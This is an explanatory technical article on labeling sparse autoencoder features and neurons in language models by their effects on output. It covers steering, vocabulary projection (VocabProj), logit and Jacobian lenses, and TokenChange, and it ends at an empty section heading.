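# Describing Neural Network Features by Their Effects on Model Output

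## Features, steering and labels drawn from activating text

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to describe the internal parts of another. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and people can't tell from the numbers alone which ones deal with French grammar and which with the weather. Researchers therefore break the model's internal activity into features and give each a short label. A feature is a single neuron, or a direction in the model's activation space, that they treat as one unit of meaning or computation. A large model can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so since 2023 researchers have used other language models for most of the labeling.

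Features are usually given input-based labels, which summarize the text that activates them. Newer, output-based labels describe what a feature makes the model output. They address a shortcoming of input-based labels that is easiest to see from a feature's place in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

### From the residual stream to the next token

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

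After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream vector x and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one column for each token in the vocabulary:

ℓ = LayerNorm(x) W_U

The entries of ℓ are the logits, one score per token. To get probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Raising the logit of "cat" by 2 while leaving the others unchanged multiplies the odds of "cat" against any other token by e², or about 7.4.

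What a layer adds to the residual stream can affect these scores in two ways. It stays in the running total, so it goes through the unembedding directly, and later layers also take it as input and add outputs that depend on it.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

The most obvious candidate for a feature is a neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of the MLP. In its simple form, the MLP takes an input h and returns act(hW₁)W₂, where act is a nonlinear function. Column j of W₁ determines how strongly neuron j responds to the input. If the response is positive, the neuron has fired, and it adds the vector in row j of W₂ to the residual stream.

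Neurons are awkward units to label because many of them fire on several unrelated kinds of text, so a label for such a neuron has to be either a list or a vague phrase. The common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull the concepts apart again. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

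z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is a vector from the model, usually the residual stream at one token. The encoder turns it into z, which has one entry for each feature and many more entries than x. The function σ sets negative values to zero (some versions also remove small positive ones), and the remaining positive entries are the activations of the active features. The decoder uses z to produce x̂, an approximation of x. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained their SAEs to keep both the squared distance between x and x̂ and the total size of the activations low. Keeping that total low makes z sparse. Their team at Anthropic built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the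 variance in the model's activations.

The decoder step is easier to read as a sum:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

where d_i is row i of W_dec, the decoder direction of feature i. Each feature thus has one vector in the encoder that reads from the model and another in the decoder that writes to it. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, accordingly separates an "encoder view" of a feature, concerned with which inputs activate it and how much, from a "decoder view" concerned with its direction. Training ties the two together to some degree, since the SAE must write back roughly what it read. What the rest of the model does with the written vector is another matter, and the encoder holds no information about it.

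### Steering and clamping

The direct way to find out what a decoder direction does is to add more of it and watch. Steering, or amplifying a feature, means raising its activation while the model runs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, run a prompt up to the layer where the SAE sits, encode the residual stream, and change a single entry of z:

z̃_i = z_i + s · z_max

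Here z_max is the largest activation in z, and s is a steering factor that the researcher chooses. The decoder turns the edited list back into a residual stream vector, and the model continues from that vector. The edit shifts the reconstruction by s · z_max · d_i, so a researcher can produce the same shift by adding that multiple of d_i directly to the residual stream, which also keeps the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. At a low steering factor the text may not change, and at a high one the model may repeat a single word until it reaches its length limit.

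Clamping is a form of steering in which the researcher sets a feature's activation to a fixed value at every token, regardless of the text. The value is often several times the highest the feature reaches on its own. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature fires on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero. When they gave the model a correct Python function and clamped this feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message. When they gave it a buggy function and clamped the feature to a large negative value, the model printed the result that a working function would have given.

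The team had interpreted these features from activating text alone, and the effects of steering matched those interpretations. This is decent evidence that input-based labels can predict effects. However, the team chose the bridge feature because it was straightforward to interpret, and warned that it was not representative.

### The activation-based pipeline

The standard way to label features at scale comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Later versions differ in the details but follow the same sequence of steps. Researchers now usually call the method MaxAct, after the maximally activating examples it relies on.

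To label features from the text that activates them, a researcher first runs a large corpus through the model and stores the activation of every feature at every token. This step takes the most computation. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the OpenAI team used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the model's training data. A feature that never activates on the chosen corpus can't be labeled this way.

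For each neuron, the OpenAI team chose the five excerpts with the highest activations. They showed these to the explainer, the language model that writes the label, as a long list of tokens with an activation value beside each. Lee and colleagues replaced the list with the plain excerpt followed by its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With the shorter prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote better labels and GPT-4 wrote labels about as good as before.

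A July 2024 blog post from the research group EleutherAI illustrates the input an explainer receives in the newer format. Three of its excerpts contain the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", each between markers that show where the feature fired. A good explainer will describe the feature as firing on idioms.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, extended the method from neurons to very large SAEs. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 examples of 32 tokens each. Labels based on only the most strongly activating examples were specific but missed much of the text on which the feature fired more weakly. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activations had better coverage,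 but some were too broad to be useful.

The last step is to score the label, and here a second language model acts as judge. There are three common scores:

- In **simulation**, the method of Bills and colleagues, the judge reads the label and some new text and guesses the feature's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.
- In **detection**, the judge reads the label and a mix of passages and picks out the passages on which the feature fires.
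- In **fuzzing**, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing need far fewer tokens than simulation, so researchers can test a label on many more passages, including passages where the feature is inactive. These inactive passages help expose labels that are too broad. EleutherAI's example is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers too much, yet it can score well in simulation because the judge will mark every "stop" and so catch all the real cases. When Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of the same labels, fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

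The original method did poorly on most neurons, even by its own measure. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of its 307,200 labels had a simulation score of 0.8 or more. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these labels on new sentences. Of the sentences that fitted a label, 64% activated the neuron, and of the sentences that activated the neuron, 50% fitted the label. Part of the problem was that simulation used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For example, if a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", the label will still get a perfect score unless "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts.

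### When a feature fires and what it does

More passages and better sampling can fix errors of that sort, but simulation, detection and fuzzing would still test only whether a label predicts when the feature will fire. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its method explained neurons "without saying anything about [their] downstream effects", and gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The label "fires on periods" would be correct whether the neuron caused later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter or added one to a count of sentences.

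Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects directly. If a neuron labeled "years" represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its value with the one it takes on a prompt about another year should change the answer accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons in their sample played the causal role their labels suggested. Inaccurate labels may not be the only reason. If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them will have little effect on the output, and Huang and colleagues themselves doubted that single neurons were the right unit of analysis.

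*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. It describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and, when active, promotes words about war. These two behaviors fit together because the feature brings the idea of war into commercial or social topics, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war". The input-based label "competitive business" accurately describes the text that activates the feature, but anyone who amplified the feature to produce text about business would get text about war instead.

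For some features, the activating text offers almost nothing to summarize. EleutherAI found one that fired on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and its explainer could find no pattern in them. The feature promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, meaning one that causes some property of the model's output that is easy to explain in ordinary language. They argue that the input side of such a feature is hard to describe because it fires wherever the model predicts that a certain kind of word is likely to come next. A full account of when it fires would have to explain how the model arrived at that prediction, while a short list of words can be enough to describe its effect.

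Output features are common enough to matter in practice. Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked 50 explanations from the EleutherAI pipeline for features of Gemma-2-2B and judged that 19 failed, 7 of them because the pipeline had not recognized an output feature. The usual scores do little to expose this mistake. A human expert described one such feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. That description scored 55% on detection, while the pipeline's description of the input pattern scored 85.5%.

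Describing a feature's effect on output requires a different kind of evidence, which researchers can get in four main ways. They can project the feature's direction onto the vocabulary with the unembedding and read off the top tokens. They can amplify the feature on sample prompts and measure which tokens it promotes or suppresses most. They can generate long passages with the feature amplified and have an explainer summarize them. Or they can inject the direction into a model and prompt the model to describe what the direction means.

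## Projecting a feature's direction onto the vocabulary

Projection is the simplest of the four methods and the only one that doesn't involve running the model. It uses only the feature's direction and the unembedding, both of which are fixed after training.

### From the logit lens to feature labels

The idea goes back to the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

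In papers from 2021 and 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues applied the same step to a model's weights. They treated each MLP layer, act(hW₁)W₂, as a set of key-value memories, with the columns of W₁ as keys and the rows of W₂ as values. Projecting a value onto the vocabulary gives a ranking of tokens, and Geva and colleagues argued that these values promote recognizable concepts.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Query Lens* why the weights are enough for this. A feature with activation a and direction v adds av to the residual stream. If W_U has one row for each token (the transpose of the form used earlier), the contribution to the logits is

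W_U(av) = a(W_U v)

The feature's activation depends on the text and determines how strongly the feature acts. It multiplies every token's score by the same number, so it can't change the order of the tokens, and the feature's direction determines which ones score highest.

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) applied the method to features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. For a typical feature, the scores across the vocabulary formed a bell curve with some outliers. The highest outliers were often related words, but the lowest often had no clear theme. Among the exceptions, "prediction features" promoted a whole class of tokens, such as verbs of a particular form, and "partition features" promoted about half the vocabulary and suppressed the rest, depending on whether a token began with a space or a capital letter.

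A person still had to look at each of these lists. In 2025 Gur-Arieh and colleagues, with Geva among them, passed the lists to an explainer and called the resulting method VocabProj. Its formula is

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

and it has five steps:

1. Take the feature's direction v. For an SAE feature this is the decoder direction, and for a neuron it is the neuron's row of W₂.
2. Apply the model's final layer normalization to v.
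3. Multiply the result by the unembedding to get w, which has one score for each token.
4. Sort the scores and keep the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
5. Give these tokens to the explainer, GPT-4o mini, and ask for one specific sentence about their shared meaning.

The prompt warns the explainer that the list may include unrelated terms, symbols and programming jargon, and instructs it not to mention that the words come from several languages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried other prompts, including some with worked examples for each model, but saw no significant improvement.

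A toy model with three tokens and a three-dimensional residual stream is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the feature's direction be (1, 0, −1), and let the rows of the unembedding be (2, 0, −1) for "war", (1, 1, 0) for "peace" and (0, 1, 1) for "cat". Before normalization, the scores are:

- war: 1×2 + 0×0 + (−1)×(−1) = 3
- peace: 1×1 + 0×1 + (−1)×0 = 1
- cat: 1×0 + 0×1 + (−1)×1 = −1

The entries of the direction have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.82. Normalization divides them by 0.82, so the scores become roughly 3.7, 1.2 and −1.2, and their order stays the same. In a real model the order might change, because the final normalization also multiplies each dimension by a learned number. Normalizing one feature's direction by itself is an approximation, since the model normalizes the whole residual stream.

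A token with a positive score can become less likely, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the three tokens start out equally likely and the feature adds 3, 1 and −1 to their logits. The probability of "war" rises from 33% to 87%, and that of "peace" falls from 33% to 12% despite its positive score.

In the toy case, "war" is at the top of the list and "cat" is at the bottom, but in the last step Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose, for simplicity, not to distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from concepts that it suppresses. A VocabProj label can therefore identify the right concept without indicating whether amplifying the feature will produce more or less of it.

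### The choice of matrices

A researcher could also project an SAE feature's encoder vector instead of its decoder direction, and could use the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into its initial vector, instead of the unembedding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the four possible combinations on 140 features from three models. To test each description, they had a language model write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more strongly on average.

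| Vector and matrix | Llama-3.1-8B: passed (95% interval) | GPT-2 small: passed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, unembedding | 27% (17–39) | 29% (12–50) |
| Encoder, unembedding | 14% (6–25) | 25% (12–46) |
| Decoder, embedding | 20% (11–31) | 25% (8–46) |
| Encoder, embedding | 16% (8–27) | 21% (8–42) |

The decoder with the unembedding scored highest on both models, but the intervals overlap a great deal. The test used 64 features from Llama-3.1-8B, so 27% and 14% correspond to about 17 and 9 features. A second test used only the decoder and compared the unembedding with the embedding on 700 features. The unembedding scored higher, with 41% to 37% on Gemma-2-2B, 14% to 12% on Llama-3.1-8B and 20% to 13% on GPT-2 small, but the intervals again overlap. In Gemma-2 the embedding and unembedding have the same weights, so the gap on that model must come from something else, such as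 the normalization step or chance.

Both tests also measured how well a description predicts when a feature fires, which isn't the main purpose of VocabProj. The choice is sound for a different reason, which is that the feature's contribution passes through the decoder and unembedding weights on its way to the output. Later output-side results support it. On GPT-2 small, Lee, Bang and colleagues reported a mean output score of 12.6% for logit-lens readings of decoder directions, against 4.3% for encoder directions. On Gemma-3-1B, the scores were 7.8% and 3.3%.

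### Counting the features with coherent projections

VocabProj returns 100 tokens for every feature, including features that have nothing to do with particular words. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to count the features whose top tokens belong together, using only the weights. They started with 23 possible measures and kept three that were only moderately correlated:

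- **Levenshtein similarity** compares spelling. The Levenshtein distance between two tokens is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. Liu and Deng divide it by the length of the longer token, subtract the result from 1, and average over all pairs among the top ten tokens. "http", "HTTP" and "https" are the kind of list they had in mind.
- **Cosine similarity** compares the embeddings of the top ten tokens, again averaged over all pairs. It can pick up words that the model represents similarly but that look different on the page.
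- **Top-100 entropy** measures how evenly the scores are spread. The top 100 scores go through the softmax (the formula that turns logits into probabilities) to give p₁ to p₁₀₀, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is near zero if one token dominates and about 4.6 if all 100 are equal.

A feature counts as "semantic" if both similarities are high enough and the entropy is low enough. One such feature, in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens. Another has "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust".

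None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, because their values form smooth distributions with a single peak. Liu and Deng therefore used the median value in a layer two-thirds of the way through each model as the cutoff for all its layers.

| Model | Layer used | Levenshtein, at least | Cosine, at least | Entropy, at most | Mean share passing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 | 24.0% |
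| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 | 20.8% |

The last column depends on the cutoff, so it doesn't measure the share of features that are "really" about words. With a cutoff at the median, half the features in the chosen layer pass each test by construction. The share of that layer passing all three would be an eighth if the tests were independent and half if they agreed perfectly. When Liu and Deng moved the cutoff to the 25th percentile, about 50% of features passed on both Gemma models, and at the 75th percentile about 10% did.

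The cutoffs also differ in strictness between models. Gemma's cutoff of 0.55 is the entropy of a feature that spreads its weight evenly over 1.7 tokens, while Llama's cutoff of 2.91 corresponds to about 18 tokens. A Llama feature can therefore pass with a much flatter list than a Gemma feature, so we can learn little from comparing 20.8% with 25.6%.

The pattern across layers is more robust. When Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the ranking of layers by pass rate barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. On both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again toward the end. On Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer.

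They explain the difference between the models with a second projection, which multiplies each feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix to find the input tokens that activate the feature. On Llama, this projection is coherent for many features in the first layers and for almost none after the first third of the model. Early features recognize input tokens, and late features predict output tokens. Llama has separate matrices for embedding input tokens and predicting output tokens, so each group is coherent in only one projection. Gemma-2 uses one matrix for both, and its encoder and decoder vectors also point in similar directions (the average cosine similarity is about 0.8 on the 9B model). An early Gemma feature that recognizes "trust" therefore tends to have "trust" at the top of its output list too.

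A clean list of tokens from an early layer of Gemma-2 may therefore describe what activates the feature as much as what it promotes. On Llama, projection gives very little to label in the early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that VocabProj's descriptions of output effects improved with depth.

In the first of two checks on their classification, Liu and Deng gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of a feature and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. They did this for 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features from each of eight layers, for each model and projection. Llama's answers agreed with the classification at a mean Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, the failing features had all failed all three measures. The test left out features that passed only one or two, whose status depends most on the cutoffs.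 The high κ therefore shows that the measures can separate clear cases, but not that the cutoffs are in the right place.

The second check was an ablation, which switches a feature off to see what changes. For each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng sampled up to 100 passing features. They ran the model on the text that activated each feature most strongly. At the token where the feature peaked, they set its activation to zero and measured how far the logit of its top projected token moved. They then did the same with a failing feature from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

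Removing the passing feature changed the logit more than removing its matched feature in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for passing features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features. In Gemma-2-9B, the median for passing features was 1.4 in layer 5 and 7.1 in layer 40. This is good evidence that a coherent projection identifies a token the feature affects, although the figures measure only the size of the change, not its direction.

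This is weaker evidence that failing features do little. The test measured the passing feature's own top token, and there was no particular reason to expect the matched feature to affect that token. Removing the matched feature also changed the prediction as a whole less, but the passing feature was probably adding a much larger vector. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activations, and they chose each text because the passing feature peaked there.

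### Meanings that are not words

Some features fail these tests because tokens don't naturally express their effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite positional features, which track where a token is in the text. Concepts whose names take several tokens are also hard to capture, since a projection can only rank individual tokens.

Even when a feature promotes a definite set of tokens, the top of the list can be misleading. Bloom and Lin describe a GPT-2 feature whose highest tokens were pairs of capital letters after a space. The scores for the full vocabulary indicated that the feature promoted capitalized tokens of many kinds, with the pairs ranked first. An explainer given only the top 50 tokens out of tens of thousands can easily write a label that is too narrow.

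Ambiguous words cause a related problem. The unembedding has one row for "bug", which covers insects, software faults and hidden microphones. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit lens puts "bug" 20.4 points above "insect", but the score alone doesn't identify the sense. To solve this, the paper trains an SAE on the rows of the unembedding, so that each token's score becomes a sum of contributions from shared features. For this prompt, the largest contributions come from features related to software defects.

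### The layers that projection skips

A more basic limitation is that projection ignores every layer between the feature and the output. Suppose only one MLP comes after the feature. If the feature adds a small vector v to the residual stream, the MLP's output changes by roughly Jv, where J is the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The unembedding's input therefore changes by roughly v + Jv. Projection includes the direct effect, v, but omits the indirect effect, Jv.

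In the toy model, v was (1, 0, −1) and "war" had the highest score. If the MLP responds by adding (−1, 2, 1), the sum is (0, 2, 0), which gives "war" a score of 0 and "peace" and "cat" a score of 2 each. The projection would still rank "war" highest, so a label based on it would be wrong.

With more layers, the indirect effects multiply. Lee, Bang and colleagues write the change in the logits for each unit of activation as

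W_U (I + J_n) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v

where I is the identity matrix and J₁ to J_n are the Jacobians of the n attention and MLP blocks after the feature (they leave out normalization). Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route through the later blocks. The logit lens retains just the term in which v passes through all of them unchanged. An early feature has more blocks ahead of it, so it has more terms to lose. Lee, Bang and colleagues find that many SAE features, especially in earlier layers, have diffuse or uninterpretable token lists under the logit lens, and they attribute this partly to the missing terms.

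The logit lens has a similar problem with whole activations. Belrose and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One reason they suggest is that a model may represent the same thing differently in different layers. Their tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer, made up of a matrix and an offset. Training adjusts this step to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025).

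The tuned lens is therefore good at estimating a model's final prediction, but it doesn't necessarily show what a single direction causes. Its translation can rely on anything in the residual stream that correlates with that prediction, whether or not later layers use it.

The Jacobian lens is a closer fit for that purpose. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final layer at the same token and at every later one. They average this Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J̄, and then compute

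softmax(W_U norm(J̄h))

for an activation h. If J̄ is the identity, this is the logit lens. The average need not take much data: *U-Space* (2026) cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that ten prompts were enough to beat established alternatives.

A researcher could replace h in the formula with a feature's decoder direction. This would improve the VocabProj list by accounting for the average behavior of later layers. The list would still be limited to single tokens, though, and Gurnee and colleagues report that even with this correction, the readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

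Lee, Bang and colleagues designed Query Lens for SAE features. It uses the product of Jacobians described above, with each Jacobian calculated on a reference text. It can also run the calculation backward from the encoder to find input tokens that would activate the feature. The researchers report coherent token lists for features that were uninterpretable under the logit lens. Unlike plain projection, Query Lens requires running the model on a text.

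### Features that act through attention

Some of the features with incoherent lists may work by changing attention. In each attention head, every position in the text produces a query vector and a key vector. A position takes most of its information from the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with its query. A feature that changes a query or a key changes where information comes from, and it can do this without promoting any particular token.

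Liu and Deng looked for such features by multiplying decoder directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer and simulating attention among all the features in the SAE's dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest attention weights added up to more than 0.95. On average, 40% of the features in a layer were query specialists on Gemma-2-2B, 54% on Gemma-2-9B and 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 doubles the Llama figure. The simulation is artificial because it makes each feature compete with the entire dictionary, when only a few hundred features might be active on a real token.

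Ablations suggest that the specialists do affect attention. In 93–100% of pairs, removing a specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing a matched feature did, although Liu and Deng again matched features only on the lengths of their directions.

In most layers of the Gemma models, features that failed the coherence tests had stronger links to attention than features that passed. The two groups overlapped substantially, so a researcher can't infer a feature's role from an incoherent list. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss such features as meaningless.

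A feature of this type may have no correct list of tokens. For example, a feature might make an attention head copy the name of the last person mentioned. It would promote "Anna" in one story and "Omar" in another, and averaging over many texts, as the Jacobian lens does, would mix the names together. Similarly, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task, can steer the model even where the logit lens can't decode them.

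## Measuring which tokens become more likely when a feature is amplified

Projection leaves out every layer between a feature and the output. TokenChange, the second method Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced, includes those layers by running the model on ordinary text, amplifying a feature, and recording which logits change.

### The procedure

1. Sample 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text.
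2. Run the model normally and record the logits at every token position.
3. Clamp the feature to a chosen value m, run the same prompts again and record the new logits.
4. For each token in the vocabulary, average the change in its logit over all positions and prompts.
5. Give the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most to the explainer, GPT-4o mini, which writes the description.

For a token t, step 4 computes

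Δ(t) = (1/1,024) Σ_p Σ_i [ℓ′_{p,i}(t) − ℓ_{p,i}(t)]

where ℓ and ℓ′ are the normal and clamped logits at position i of prompt p. The model makes a prediction after every token, so 32 prompts of 32 tokens give 1,024 predictions. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so a researcher can do the normal run once and reuse its average for every feature. Each feature then costs one pass over 1,024 tokens.

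A companion blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, discusses a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. The words that most activate it include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens most associated with its output include "week", "weekend" and "year". This suggests the feature fires on events and promotes words about their timing, as in "election year". TokenChange's label for it covers time periods, "particularly weeks and weekends", but also programming and markup elements for building templates. The second part is probably noise. If a few markup tokens were among the 40, the explainer's label would have covered them too.

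### What the later layers add

In the earlier toy model, projection wrongly ranked "war" first because it left out the effect of a later MLP. TokenChange would give the correct changes of 0 for "war" and 2 each for "peace" and "cat", because the clamped logits include the MLP's response.

Clamping also captures effects that a Jacobian misses. Suppose a later neuron fires only when its input exceeds 5, and its input is 3 on some prompt. If the feature raises that input by 1, the neuron stays inactive, and the Jacobian through this neuron is zero at that point. If a stronger clamp raises the input by 4, the neuron fires and its output reaches the logits. Attention can change as well. Because the clamp applies at every token, later positions may receive altered information from earlier ones or attend to different positions.

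Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal. But the two methods' descriptions were similar enough that the researchers left TokenChange out of a manual comparison of labels, and their scores on output effects are usually within a few points of each other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Input to Output* that projection comes closer to the measured effect of steering in deeper layers, so TokenChange's extra model runs should matter most for features in the early and middle layers.

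### How strongly to clamp

The same value of m can be a very large change for one feature and a barely noticeable one for another, because features differ in how strongly they normally fire and residual stream vectors tend to be longer in later layers. Templeton and colleagues set the clamp at a multiple of each feature's maximum activation. This requires activation data, which TokenChange otherwise doesn't need, and it is impossible for a feature that has never fired.

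Another option is to fix the size of the effect. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated steered text to test their labels, they chose clamp values that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They settled on KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. At 1, a feature described as "purchasing activities" made the model write "purchase" over and over. TokenChange is less prone to this breakdown because its prompts are fixed and the model never continues from its own degraded output, but a strong clamp still puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself.

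A very strong clamp also leaves the later layers with almost no influence on the result. In GPT-2, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, each layer normalizes its input, so its output stays bounded however large the input becomes. If a researcher keeps raising m for a residual stream feature with direction v, the term mv eventually becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The final normalization then returns nearly the same vector on every prompt, and the logits approach the scores that VocabProj calculates. The token lists from TokenChange and VocabProj would still differ somewhat, because TokenChange subtracts the normal logits and so moves common tokens down. A tiny push gives the response that the Jacobian predicts, so TokenChange adds the most information at intermediate strengths.

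*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to avoid the weakest settings too. It finds that as steering gets stronger, off-target tokens start to lose probability while tokens for the target concept are still gaining it. The tokens that gain the most probability under a weak clamp may therefore include more unrelated words than those under a moderate clamp.

### Logits or probabilities

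Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduce TokenChange as a way to find the tokens whose probabilities change most, but the calculation uses logits. A token's logit can rise while its probability falls, as happened to "peace" in the toy model, so *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) recommends subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. This correction would not change TokenChange's ranking of the tokens, since it shifts every token's average change by the same amount, but it would change how to interpret the signs. If a clamp raises the average logit by 3, a token whose logit rises by only 1 has fallen by 2 relative to the average.

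Ranking tokens by their change in logit can also give a different order from ranking them by their change in probability. Suppose a clamp raises one token's logit by 1.8 and another's by 3, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the first token starts with a probability of 10% and the second with one in a billion, the first rises to about 40% and the second to about one in 75 million. TokenChange ranks the second token higher, although the model will almost never produce it.

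Ranking by probability would have the opposite bias. On random text, the most likely next tokens are mostly common words and punctuation, which would crowd out the specialized vocabulary that a feature promotes. Logits are probably better for finding out what a feature is about, and probabilities for predicting what the model will write.

With Gemma-2, a researcher must also decide whether to measure logits before or after the model's soft cap, which keeps its final scores within a fixed range and compresses changes to scores that are already large. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) checked eight features and found that changes measured before and after the cap differed by as much as 1.44.

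### Random prompts or prompts where the feature fires

A typical SAE feature is inactive on most random text, so TokenChange mainly measures what happens when a researcher forces a feature on where the model would not have used it. This suits anyone who wants to steer the model, because steering does the same thing. Templeton and colleagues, for example, steered in contexts where their features were inactive. Using random prompts also avoids having to search a corpus for text that activates the feature.

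Random prompts are a poorer guide to what a feature does in normal use. For example, amplifying the feature that brings war into business text might make "war" slightly more likely everywhere, even in a recipe or a software license. But few random prompts would contain "trade" or "bidding" just before the prediction, so the list of tokens would not show the contexts in which the feature matters.

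The alternative is to measure the effect where the feature fires. Liu and Deng did so when they switched features off at the token where each one peaked, and Liu, Li and colleagues amplify features in the contexts that trigger them. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, estimate the effect without changing any activation. They use transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of an MLP layer. After a feature fires, they calculate how much it contributed to the logit of each token that the model went on to generate:

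contribution = a (d · J · u_t)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, J is the Jacobian of the later layers on that text, and u_t is the unembedding vector for token t. The tokens that the feature influenced are then highlighted for the explainer. This method measures the feature's effect at its natural strength, but the Jacobian treats attention patterns and other nonlinear steps as fixed, so it would miss a feature whose main effect is to redirect attention. Running the model with the feature clamped could detect that effect.

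### Raised and lowered tokens

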